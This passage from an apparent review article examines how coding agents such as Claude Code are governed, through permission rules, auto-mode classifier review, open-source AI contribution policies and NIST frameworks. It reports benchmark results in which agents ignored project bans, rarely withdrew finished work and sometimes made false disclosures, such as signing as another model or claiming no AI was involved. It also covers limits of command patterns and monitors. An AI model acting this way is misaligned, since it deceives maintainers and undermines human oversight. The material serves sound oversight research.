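The first three results are what the maintainers wanted. The fourth is right today, because nobody is releasing anything, but Claude Code will also refuse on release day. Adding `npm publish` to the allow list changes nothing, since the deny rule still matches first. Moving it from the deny list to the allow list lets the agent publish at any time. Moving it to the ask list makes Claude Code show the same prompt every time, and the user has to work out whether the condition holds.

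A pattern can separate two cases only if their commands differ. The maintainers could treat `npm publish --dry-run`, which uploads nothing, differently from `npm publish` because the text is different. But an intended release and a mistaken one can use the same command, and a pattern can't separate them because the maintainers' decision to release isn't part of the command.

A hook could check for a sign of that decision, such as a version tag on the current commit. The team would then have to define "cutting a release" precisely enough for a script to test, and prevent the agent from creating the tag itself. This is ordinary programming, though it takes much more work than copying a sentence into a settings file.

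Anthropic also warns that command patterns in general cover the way the model usually writes a command and are not a security boundary around the program, so a restriction that must hold needs the sandbox.

### How many written security rules have a matching setting

Yan's study measured how often developers write security rules that Claude Code could enforce without extra programming. It took 481 public CLAUDE.md files from a GitHub search on 14 August 2026, split them into lines and sentences, and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules, meaning that breaking them could expose data, interrupt a system, bypass an approval or harm privacy. The model found a matching built-in setting for 144 of the 870 (16.6%).

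A setting counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whoever has to approve it. A setting that would also block many safe actions did not count. Hooks did not count either, because they require the developer to write code or hand the decision to another model.

Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 lines without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample had 60 lines from each of three groups: those the model had classed as not about security, as security rules without a match, and as security rules with one. The estimate fell sharply when the annotators applied the definition strictly:

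| Standard | Rules with a matching setting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One annotator, loose matching | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Two annotators, strict matching, disagreements resolved | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

The model's error rates account for the gap between the first and last rows. Its precision on matches was 0.350, so the annotators accepted only 35% of the matches it reported, although it missed none that they found. On whether a line was a security rule at all, its precision was 0.894 and its recall 0.672, so it found only about two-thirds of the real ones. Correcting both counts gives:

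- true matches: 144 × 0.350 ≈ 50
- true security rules among the 4,661 lines: 870 × 0.894 / 0.672 ≈ 1,157
- share with a match: 50 / 1,157 ≈ 4.4%.

The correction lowers the number of matches and raises the number of rules. Dividing 50 by the original 870 would give 5.8%, but would leave out the security rules the model missed.

Most of the false matches, like the trouble with `npm publish`, occurred because the model matched on a command, path or web domain that a permission rule could name, without accounting for the rest of the sentence. A permission file can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because its patterns don't inspect the contents of a commit. Another rule let the server read a particular database field but never write to it, which no file path can express. By contrast, a single deny rule covers "do not run rails credentials" because it names one command without conditions.

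A rule's wording is a poor guide to whether a built-in setting matches it. The model labelled 23% of rules beginning with "never" as having a match, against 19% for "do not" and 25% for "always", but the margins of error are wide and overlap. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because a developer who adds a security rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Among other remedies, Yan proposes that the harness show beside each rule whether a built-in setting backs it.

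#### What the 4.4% covers

An annotator read 50 whole files and found 95 security rules. The search for rule words found 63 of them (66.3%). The rules it missed might have matches more often than those it found. But even if every missed rule had a match, only about 37% of all the rules would have one (0.663 × 4.4% + 33.7%), so most would still lack a match.

The sample also leans towards small and new projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. When Yan used the model to classify CLAUDE.md files from the *Agent READMEs* collection, the share with a match rose from 16.6% to 25.1%. No annotator checked the 25.1% figure, and the model had overcounted heavily in the first sample, so the true share in the second is probably lower too.

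The study measured only whether a developer could enforce each rule, as written, with Claude Code's documented settings of August 2026. It did not check whether projects had switched those settings on. A low share does not mean that the other rules go unenforced, because a team may use hooks, a secret scanner or automated tests on its server, none of which Yan examined.

The strict standard's treatment of prompts is also debatable. An ask rule counts as a match for "commit and push only when asked", because the prompt supplies the required approval, but an ask rule for `npm publish` doesn't count, because the prompt appears whether or not a release is under way. A maintainer might reasonably accept the prompt in both cases, since the person answering it knows whether a release is under way, though the protection depends on that person reading the prompt.

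### The person who answers the prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how developers respond to permission requests. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

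Of the developers surveyed, 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. In addition, 61.7% say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% say they would never give it full administrator rights. These limits don't depend on the task, so deny rules suit them much better than prompts do.

These accounts are self-reported and come from volunteers who may care about permissions more than most, so they probably overstate how carefully developers read. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate is hard to interpret alone because most requests from a competent agent deserve approval, so a careful reader might approve nearly as many as a careless one. The interviews are better evidence of fatigue. One participant stopped caring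 after seeing many similar requests, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A developer who clicks "no" may be rejecting one command or the whole plan, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which.

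#### Rules that people write in advance

If people tire of permission prompts, they might do better to decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

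One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had not already allowed. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. It then answered any remaining prompts.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Unnecessary actions blocked |
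|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not reliably save time overall once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

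The participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. In this group, 148 unnecessary actions went ahead, 133 with a person's approval and 15 under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information was unnecessary, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this category and 10 chose "never".

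The deny rules that people wrote blocked everything they covered, so the experiment doesn't show that deny rules fail. The experiment also differs from coding. Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were very broad, while a developer can write a much narrower rule, such as one for `npm publish`. Yan also cannot explain why people with standing rules approved more at the prompt than the others did. Still, the result suggests that an ask rule protects less than it appears to, because it blocks nothing unless someone says no.

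### Repeated approval or automated review

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial products tend to offer a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users can barely see or control. They surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not give it in advance. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions by itself under a setting named "Needs approval", and users could stop this only by blocking the tool or withdrawing its access. Codex had an explicit switch for automated review, which was off by default and could be set only for all tools in a session at once.

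Michael and Roesner checked 21 research proposals for low user effort, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change their permissions later, whereas most of the commercial products did. Of the five products, only Codex is a coding agent. The companies don't publish how their systems work inside, so the findings about the products describe what a user could observe at the time.

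Claude Code was not among the five, and its auto mode addresses some of the criticism about transparency. Users can switch it off, print its full list of rules and see what it recently blocked. The classifier reads the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code omits the results of those calls from the requests it sends for review, so that hostile text in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including force pushes, production deployments and the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

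Because the classifier reads CLAUDE.md and the conversation, it can take account of a condition like "only when cutting a release", which no command pattern can express. The drawback is that a model is again interpreting text. If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the harness doesn't store the request as a rule, so Claude Code can lose it when summarising a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee and says that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Research cited by Yan found that automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's request when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

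None of these studies compares people and a classifier on the same coding actions, so they don't directly show which makes fewer mistakes. Yan's experiment on standing rules comes closest. The reviewing model referred all seven unnecessary actions to a person, and the participants then approved 46.1% of them. The model made only one fixed decision per action, so this is a small test of its judgement. Still, the people were the weaker part of that system, even though they had only ten prompts to answer. In auto mode, the classifier blocks an action itself and the user has to step in to allow it. This prevents users from approving the action with a quick click on "yes", but it relies more on the classifier's judgement.

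Either way, someone may later want to know who or what approved an action. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of their respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. According to Soldani, Claude Code can export its permission decisions and mode changes to an organisation's monitoring system. The bank could therefore show these records to its auditor if it had already turned on the export.

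The evidence favours using permission prompts sparingly. Actions that are never acceptable belong in the deny list, backed by a sandbox where the limit must hold. Automated review is a reasonable way to handle the many routine commands that a tired developer would approve anyway. `npm publish` is one of the few actions that warrant an ask rule. Releases are infrequent, so maintainers are less likely to approve the prompt out of habit, and they know whether a release is under way.

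## Project policies on AI contributions and code review

A project can put deny rules in its repository, but they work only if the contributor's harness reads them. A contributor may use a different harness or delete the settings file, and the maintainers would see only the finished pull request. A contribution policy avoids this problem because it applies to the contributor, and it usually makes a human answerable for whatever the agent produced. Maintainers publish it in CONTRIBUTING.md (the file where many projects explain how to submit changes), in a separate file such as AI_POLICY.md, or in AGENTS.md.

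### What the policies protect

Before coding agents, maintainers could usually assume that a human author understood the patch, that someone could vouch for its origin, and that the contributor had put in enough effort to justify the reviewer's time. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) argues that agents strain all three assumptions at once.

Understanding matters most during review. If a maintainer asks why the login fix also changes how long a session lasts, the volunteer should be able to answer. A volunteer who pastes the question into Claude Code and sends back the reply adds nothing, because the maintainer could have asked the agent directly. Rust Analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, therefore requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI".

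Many projects use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Contributors agree to it by adding a `Signed-off-by` line with their name to the commit. An agent can add this line, but nobody could hold the agent accountable for the statement.

The strain on reviewers' time gets the most attention. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that plausible patches have become easier to produce but harder to review. It cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. In 2025, after closing a wave of fabricated security reports written with AI, Stenberg described the burden as "death by a thousand slops". ("AI slop" is low-quality material produced in bulk with AI.) False security reports are especially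 burdensome because a maintainer can't safely ignore one until someone has checked it. A reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code stepped down because of time lost to AI slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

Reviewers also spend time on newcomers in the hope that some will stay. In a kernel mailing-list thread of July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, one developer said they try to review small fixes from first-time contributors, but do not bother if a patch "reeks of AI". The developer conceded that an agent could do most of this clean-up work, but said the purpose was to get people excited about contributing. A correct patch can therefore still waste the reviewer's effort. Some projects now bar AI from issues they label as easy, perhaps for the same reason.

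### What 281 policies require

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand. Of the same 2,000 repositories, 775 had an instruction file for agents. Maintainers therefore write instructions for agents more often than policies for the people who use them, although the researchers probably missed some policies because they examined instruction files only if they contained the word "policy".

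Most policies allow AI-written code, but fewer than half address anything else that contributors do:

| Activity | Permit | Encourage | Forbid | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 76.2% | 7.1% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 13.9% | 0.7% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 15.7% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Most policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code, and only 15 (5.3%) forbid it for every kind of contribution. More policies forbid AI in conversation than in code. DuckDB, a database project, may hide comments that its maintainers believe an AI wrote.

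Projects that allow AI contributions usually set conditions. Of the policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, meaning the contributor has to review, test or be able to explain the work. Contributors must disclose their use of AI under 48.8% of the policies, and 43.4% explicitly make them accountable. The other 56.6% don't mention accountability, but none of them exempts contributors from it, and a project that uses the DCO already has a person's signature on each patch.

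Bans are clearly the exception among popular projects with a written policy, although Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions. Whether the conditions the popular projects place on AI contributions amount to heavy curtailment is a matter of judgement.

It is also unclear whether projects are becoming more permissive. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI. The later study cites the rise to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction. But the two studies sorted policies differently. The earlier one counted 51% as welcoming AI and 22% as discouraging it, while the later one counted 7.1% as encouraging it and 14.9% as forbidding it. A policy that discourages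 AI without banning it could be counted as either allowing or not allowing AI, so the five-point difference is weak evidence of a trend.

#### What maintainers threaten to do

Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against AI slop in the policies. These include closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning or blocking users (39), and refusing contributions from fully autonomous agents (26). The remaining 32 are more varied. Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone but existing collaborators. Vitest labels fully automated submissions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

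These counts show what maintainers reserve the right to do, not how often they do it or whether it works. Hora and colleagues also worry about the harm to legitimate contributors. If PocketBase stops accepting contributions from strangers, a newcomer with a good hand-written fix can't submit it either.

Projects often revise their AI policies soon after adopting them. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy and found that 51% had changed at least once, even though maintainers had created 84 of the files in 2026. Of the 31 commit messages that clearly explained a change, eight were about quality controls, seven were about disclosure, and only three were about restricting the use of AI.

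### The Linux kernel, Ghostty and Zig

The Linux kernel documentation's current *AI Coding Assistants* page allows AI-written code but forbids agents to add a `Signed-off-by` line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

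The document also gives instructions to the assistant. If it finds a nontrivial bug, it must try to build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug no longer looks real. Otherwise, it must write a fix, check that the fix works and state anything it could not test. It then leaves the human to send the result, because the assistant "must never send anything itself". This saves reviewers time by moving the checking to the contributor's machine.

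Ghostty, a terminal program, also allows AI but demands more disclosure. Its policy, as reproduced by Hora and Robbes, requires contributors to name the tool they used and say how much of the work it did. Under the policy, anyone who can't explain a change without AI should not contribute. AI may help write issues and discussion posts if a human has reviewed and edited the text. Ghostty's maintainers put people who submit obvious slop on a public list and block their future contributions. Other projects may consult the list, so for a developer who works on many projects, being listed is a heavier penalty than having a patch rejected.

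The Zig programming language project bans all content generated by a language model, "whether it be code or prose". NLnet Labs, which writes software for internet infrastructure, excludes model output from code and documentation, while yt-dlp, a video downloader, forbids any use of AI tools for any kind of contribution. If Claude Code finds the cause of the volunteer's login bug and the volunteer writes the fix and the description by hand, the submission seems to comply with Zig's wording because it contains no generated content. The same submission would violate yt-dlp's policy.

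Conditional policies leave more to argue about than bans do. Hora and colleagues mention LLVM, a large compiler project whose community has publicly debated how its AI policy fits with its code of conduct and everyday practice.

### Conflicting rules on disclosure

Some coding agents add a `Co-authored-by` line naming themselves by default, so the volunteer's commit may end with one. Projects differ on whether they allow this. The three policies below come from Hora and colleagues.

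| Project | Rule | The default line |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Kafka | Add `Co-Authored-By`, `Generated-by` or a similar line | Complies |
| RustPython | Add `Assisted-by` with the agent and model, and do not use `Co-authored-by` | Breaks the rule |
| Requests | Remove any co-author line for a language model | Breaks the rule |

Requests, a popular Python library, prohibits co-author lines for agents and requires contributors to "take full ownership of every line". A co-author line presents the agent as sharing authorship, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the human alone is responsible. RustPython avoids this problem by recording the agent as a tool. Both positions are reasonable, but no single contributor habit or harness default can satisfy all three projects.

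Projects also disagree about where disclosure belongs and how much AI use triggers it. Of the 105 stated locations Hora and colleagues found, 68 were the pull request description and 28 the commit message. Many policies require disclosure only of "significant" or "substantial" use. Godot, a game engine, sets an unusually precise threshold by presuming that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and promises not to penalise anyone for misjudging the boundary between the last two. Hora and Robbes quote ClickHouse, a database project that regards AI as a normal tool like a keyboard and doesn't require disclosure.

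### How the kernel's disclosure tag failed

The Linux kernel project tried a standard disclosure line for most of 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus on AI at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. The resulting document, *AI Coding Assistants*, shipped with Linux 7.0. That version of the document asked contributors to add an `Assisted-by` tag naming the agent and the model version.

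In July, the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, because naming the model gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) asked for consensus before applying the change and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches. The September kernel documentation used the shorter form.

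By then, developers were debating whether to keep any tag. In the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one reviewer used the tag to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wrote that the tag was already useful for many patches in the areas he looks after, and that contributors who lied about it would bear the responsibility.

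Developers who objected said the tag was vague and impossible to enforce. The document did not define how much AI help required the tag. One developer listed several levels of help, from generating a whole patch with one prompt to using a model only to find a bug and then fixing it by hand, and asked which required the tag. Another pointed out that contributors could deny using AI, and that honest contributors would be at a disadvantage if reviewers gave tagged patches a lower priority. A reply argued that dishonest contributors would be at a disadvantage too, since kernel development depends on trust and maintainers would hold anyone they thought was deceiving them to a higher standard.

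Of 18,533 commits in a nearly finished version of Linux 7.3, about 10% had the AI disclosure tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that AI use was much more common. Levin, who had pushed for the original policy, proposed removing the tag because many contributors didn't know about it and others left it out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman changed his position and supported the removal. The proposal was still awaiting approval in mid-October, but by early November the requirement was gone from the kernel's documentation.

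Nobody knows the true rate of AI use in those commits, so we can't calculate from the 10% what share of AI users complied. The figure does show that a missing tag was very weak evidence of human work, and a reviewer who relied on it would often have been wrong.

Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change. The maintainers suggested putting the information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches. Reviewers then have it when they need it, though it isn't stored in the commit history.

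LPAR fairly objects that it will be hard to find out later whether AI-written code caused a defect. The mailing list's archive preserves cover letters, but an investigator would have to match each commit with an old email. LPAR also objects that mixing in unmarked AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. This objection is more speculative. It relies on Copyright Office guidance about how applicants should describe AI material when they register a work, and LPAR concedes that the courts have not settled the question.

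### Whether agents find the policy

Some projects address agents directly and rely on them to notice policies that contributors miss. An early draft of the kernel's document, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, included a passage for the project's front page that instructed AI assistants to read the rules before contributing. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets.

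Yang and colleagues tested in July 2026 whether agents read and follow such rules. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 real issues from 49 repositories with AI policies. Each issue tests one of four rules: refuse to contribute because the project bans AI, disclose the use of AI, run the required checks, or leave a particular step to a human. The agent received the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. A program checked directly observable actions, such as whether a test had run, and a language model judged the rest.

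Yang and colleagues tested three harnesses: Codex, once with GPT-5.3-Codex and once with GPT-5.5; Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6; and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark was published in July, and some of these models now have successors, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which Tsuchida and colleagues used in their wording experiment. The exact rates may therefore no longer hold.

When the harness did not load the rule automatically, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent had not opened the policy. Most of the violations therefore reflect ignorance of the policy rather than defiance of it, much like those by the kernel contributors who had never heard of the tag.

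### Adding a step and holding back

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways to raise compliance. They added a general reminder to AGENTS.md, quoted the rule there in full, or waited for a violation and sent the agent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied. The feedback rows include runs that complied from the start.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
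|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse, after feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Disclose, unaided | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| Disclose, after feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Run checks, unaided | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| Run checks, rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| Run checks, after feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
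| Leave step to human, unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave step to human, after feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents follow rules that add a step, such as disclosing or testing, much more often than rules that require them to hold back. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training never rewards them for stopping.

GPT-5.5 refused in one of 30 runs after the reminder and in three of 30 when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition. After feedback, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs, DeepSeek in four of 27 and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30. GPT-5.5 never withdrew, although it had sometimes refused at the outset. It may be easier to stop an agent before it starts than to make it discard finished work, but there were too few refusals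 to establish that.

The contrast is also less clear for the rules that add a step. Quoting the rule on checks made no real difference to any agent; only feedback did. But quotation improved disclosure for three of the four agents. A maintainer who copies the whole policy into AGENTS.md should therefore expect more disclosure but not more testing.

Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models resist bans more, because GPT-5.5 never withdrew and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew twice. A difference of two runs in 30 is too small to support this. The results for leaving a step to a human are even weaker evidence, because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%.

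Some agents made false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. Yang and colleagues recommend that the harness fill in the disclosure, because it can identify the model it is running. This would correct the model names, but the conflicting formats at Kafka and RustPython would remain.

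The zeros for refusal show that a volunteer who hasn't read the policy is unlikely to learn about the ban from the agent. They don't show that agents submit banned patches on their own initiative, because the benchmark counts commits and a finished description as a submission, while a policy like Zig's restricts what people send to the project. A volunteer may ask an agent to repair a private copy of the code without breaking that rule, and an agent that refused would be disobeying the volunteer.

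A rule that reserves a step for a human is easier to enforce outside the model when the step is a single command. Kernel developers submit patches by email, and a contributor who uses Claude Code could block the usual command for this by denying `Bash(git send-email *)`. This protection is voluntary, because the kernel's maintainers don't control contributors' settings.

To enforce bans, Yang and colleagues recommend project-side controls, such as requiring human review, having a bot close AI-written pull requests, or blocking the merge with an automated check. These work well against agents that identify themselves. A bot that looks for a `Co-authored-by` line will miss a patch if the author deleted that line, and may catch only contributors who disclosed their use of AI.

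### Bans that nobody can police

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thinks rules against particular tools are stupid. According to Linuxiac, he argued in October that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested that the project might as well forbid compilers. On this view, a ban on agents is the wrong test because it excludes careful experts who use them and still admits careless beginners who don't.

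These policies are also hard to enforce because a maintainer can suspect that a patch is AI-written but can rarely prove it, and a false accusation may drive away a good contributor. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, allows AI but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use, so even there an honest contributor whose style resembles a model's could have a patch rejected.

A rule can still be useful even if people can break it unnoticed. The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart made this argument against Torvalds, saying that the project needs clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignore them. A ban tells honest contributors what the community wants before they start work on a patch. It also lets a maintainer close an obviously generated pull request without debating its quality line by line. Some communities also care about more than code quality. The social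 network Mastodon discourages AI contributions, citing the importance of "genuine human interaction", a concern that even a perfect AI-written patch would not address.

How well this works depends on how many contributors read and follow the rules, which researchers have barely measured. Hora and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. That is encouraging for policies in general, but most policies permit AI, so it provides little evidence about bans.

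The kernel's maintainers have begun to use AI to review patches. Posch reports that the project has a budget for Meta's models and runs several models on each patch, partly so that they can catch one another's hallucinations. If this catches bad patches before a person has to read them, it would ease the shortage of reviewer time that drives many restrictions. It wouldn't address Mastodon's concern about human interaction or give the kernel's mentors newcomers to teach.

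## NIST's risk framework and its work on agents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), or AI RMF, is voluntary guidance for organisations that have to make decisions about any sort of AI, such as which systems to use, what those systems can access and who is responsible for the results. An employer such as a bank can make all of these decisions for the coding agents its programmers use. An open-source project can hold a contributor responsible for an agent's work, but it can't control the contributor's machine.

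The framework has four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies and roles. Map covers a system's setting and the risks that come with it. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, Govern applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

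The framework divides each function into categories and then subcategories. There are 72 subcategories in all, and each describes an outcome. The table quotes one subcategory from each function and gives one way the bank could apply it to coding agents.

| Subcategory | NIST's wording | Possible application at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" | Keep a list of the teams that use coding agents and the repositories they use them in |
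| Map 3.5 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Decide which agent actions need a person's approval, and check that the approval works |
| Measure 2.4 | The system's behaviour is "monitored when in production" | Collect session records and look for blocked or unexpected commands |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms exist to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" | Be able to switch an agent off on every machine, and name the person who decides |

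Banks could apply Map 3.5 quite differently. One might require a person to approve every command, while another lets a classifier review the commands and has a person read only the finished pull request. Both would have defined and documented a process for human oversight, but Map 3.5 also calls for that process to be assessed. A bank that tested its process might find, as Salerno and colleagues did in their survey, that some developers approve requests by default.

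Measure 2.4 is hard to apply without interpreting "in production," which normally means in live use. The bank's customer chatbot is in production in that sense, but Claude Code runs on programmers' laptops, and only the code it writes reaches customers. The bank could reasonably monitor the chatbot and treat the coding agent as an office tool, even though only the agent can delete a database.

NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The bank decides whether it can tolerate one mistaken deployment a year and which outcomes to pursue first. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, describes the framework as a process for managing risk rather than a fixed set of controls. NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions, which are also optional.

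This freedom makes the framework's effect hard to measure. Two organisations that use the AI RMF may have no practices in common, so comparing their incidents would reveal little about the framework. NIST collects examples of organisations that use it, but these don't show that the framework reduced incidents.

### More specific NIST documents

NIST has three more specific lines of guidance on AI systems, but they cover coding agents less fully than their titles can suggest.

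The Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, adapts the framework to models that produce text, images or code. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as a way to identify risks unique to generative AI, with proposed actions for managing them. Most of its twelve risks concern what a model produces or reveals, such as false statements or private data. That focus suits a chatbot, but with a coding agent the bank also has to consider the model's actions, because even an accurate agent can run a command that nobody wanted.

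SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is mainly about developing AI models securely, though its title could easily be taken to mean writing software with AI. NIST describes it as identifying the model artifacts that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. Anthropic could apply it when training Claude, and the bank could apply it if it trained or adapted its own model. The relevant document for the agent's fix to the login bug is SP 800-218, the general framework that SP 800-218A supplements. It applies to the fix as it would to handwritten code.

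The control overlays should eventually come closest to a coding agent's daily work. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An organisation normally starts from a baseline, a standard selection from the catalogue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and extra guidance, made by tailoring such a baseline. The tailoring fits the selection to one type of system.

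SP 800-53's existing control on least privilege shows how this could work. It limits users, and programs acting on their behalf, to the access their tasks require. An overlay for agents could add that a coding agent must not inherit its user's access to live systems. An auditor could then compare the agent's permissions with its tasks, which is a much more definite check than asking whether the bank has a process for human oversight.

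NIST proposes five use cases for the overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Digital Health Insights gives coding assistants as an example of the single-agent case, so a programmer running one Claude Code session would fit there. NIST describes a multi-agent system as several agents working together with limited human supervision. The bank would have such a system if one agent wrote the fix, another reviewed it and a third deployed it. It would then also need to know what authority each agent passed to the next.

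### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 NIST brought its work on agents together under one programme in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI companies. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says NIST was worried that, without confidence in agents and common ways to connect them, the market would fragment and fewer organisations would adopt agents.

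NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) page sets out three lines of work:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also takes part in the international bodies that set standards.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that stop agents and tools from working together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
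- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests to inform protocols and help buyers compare products.

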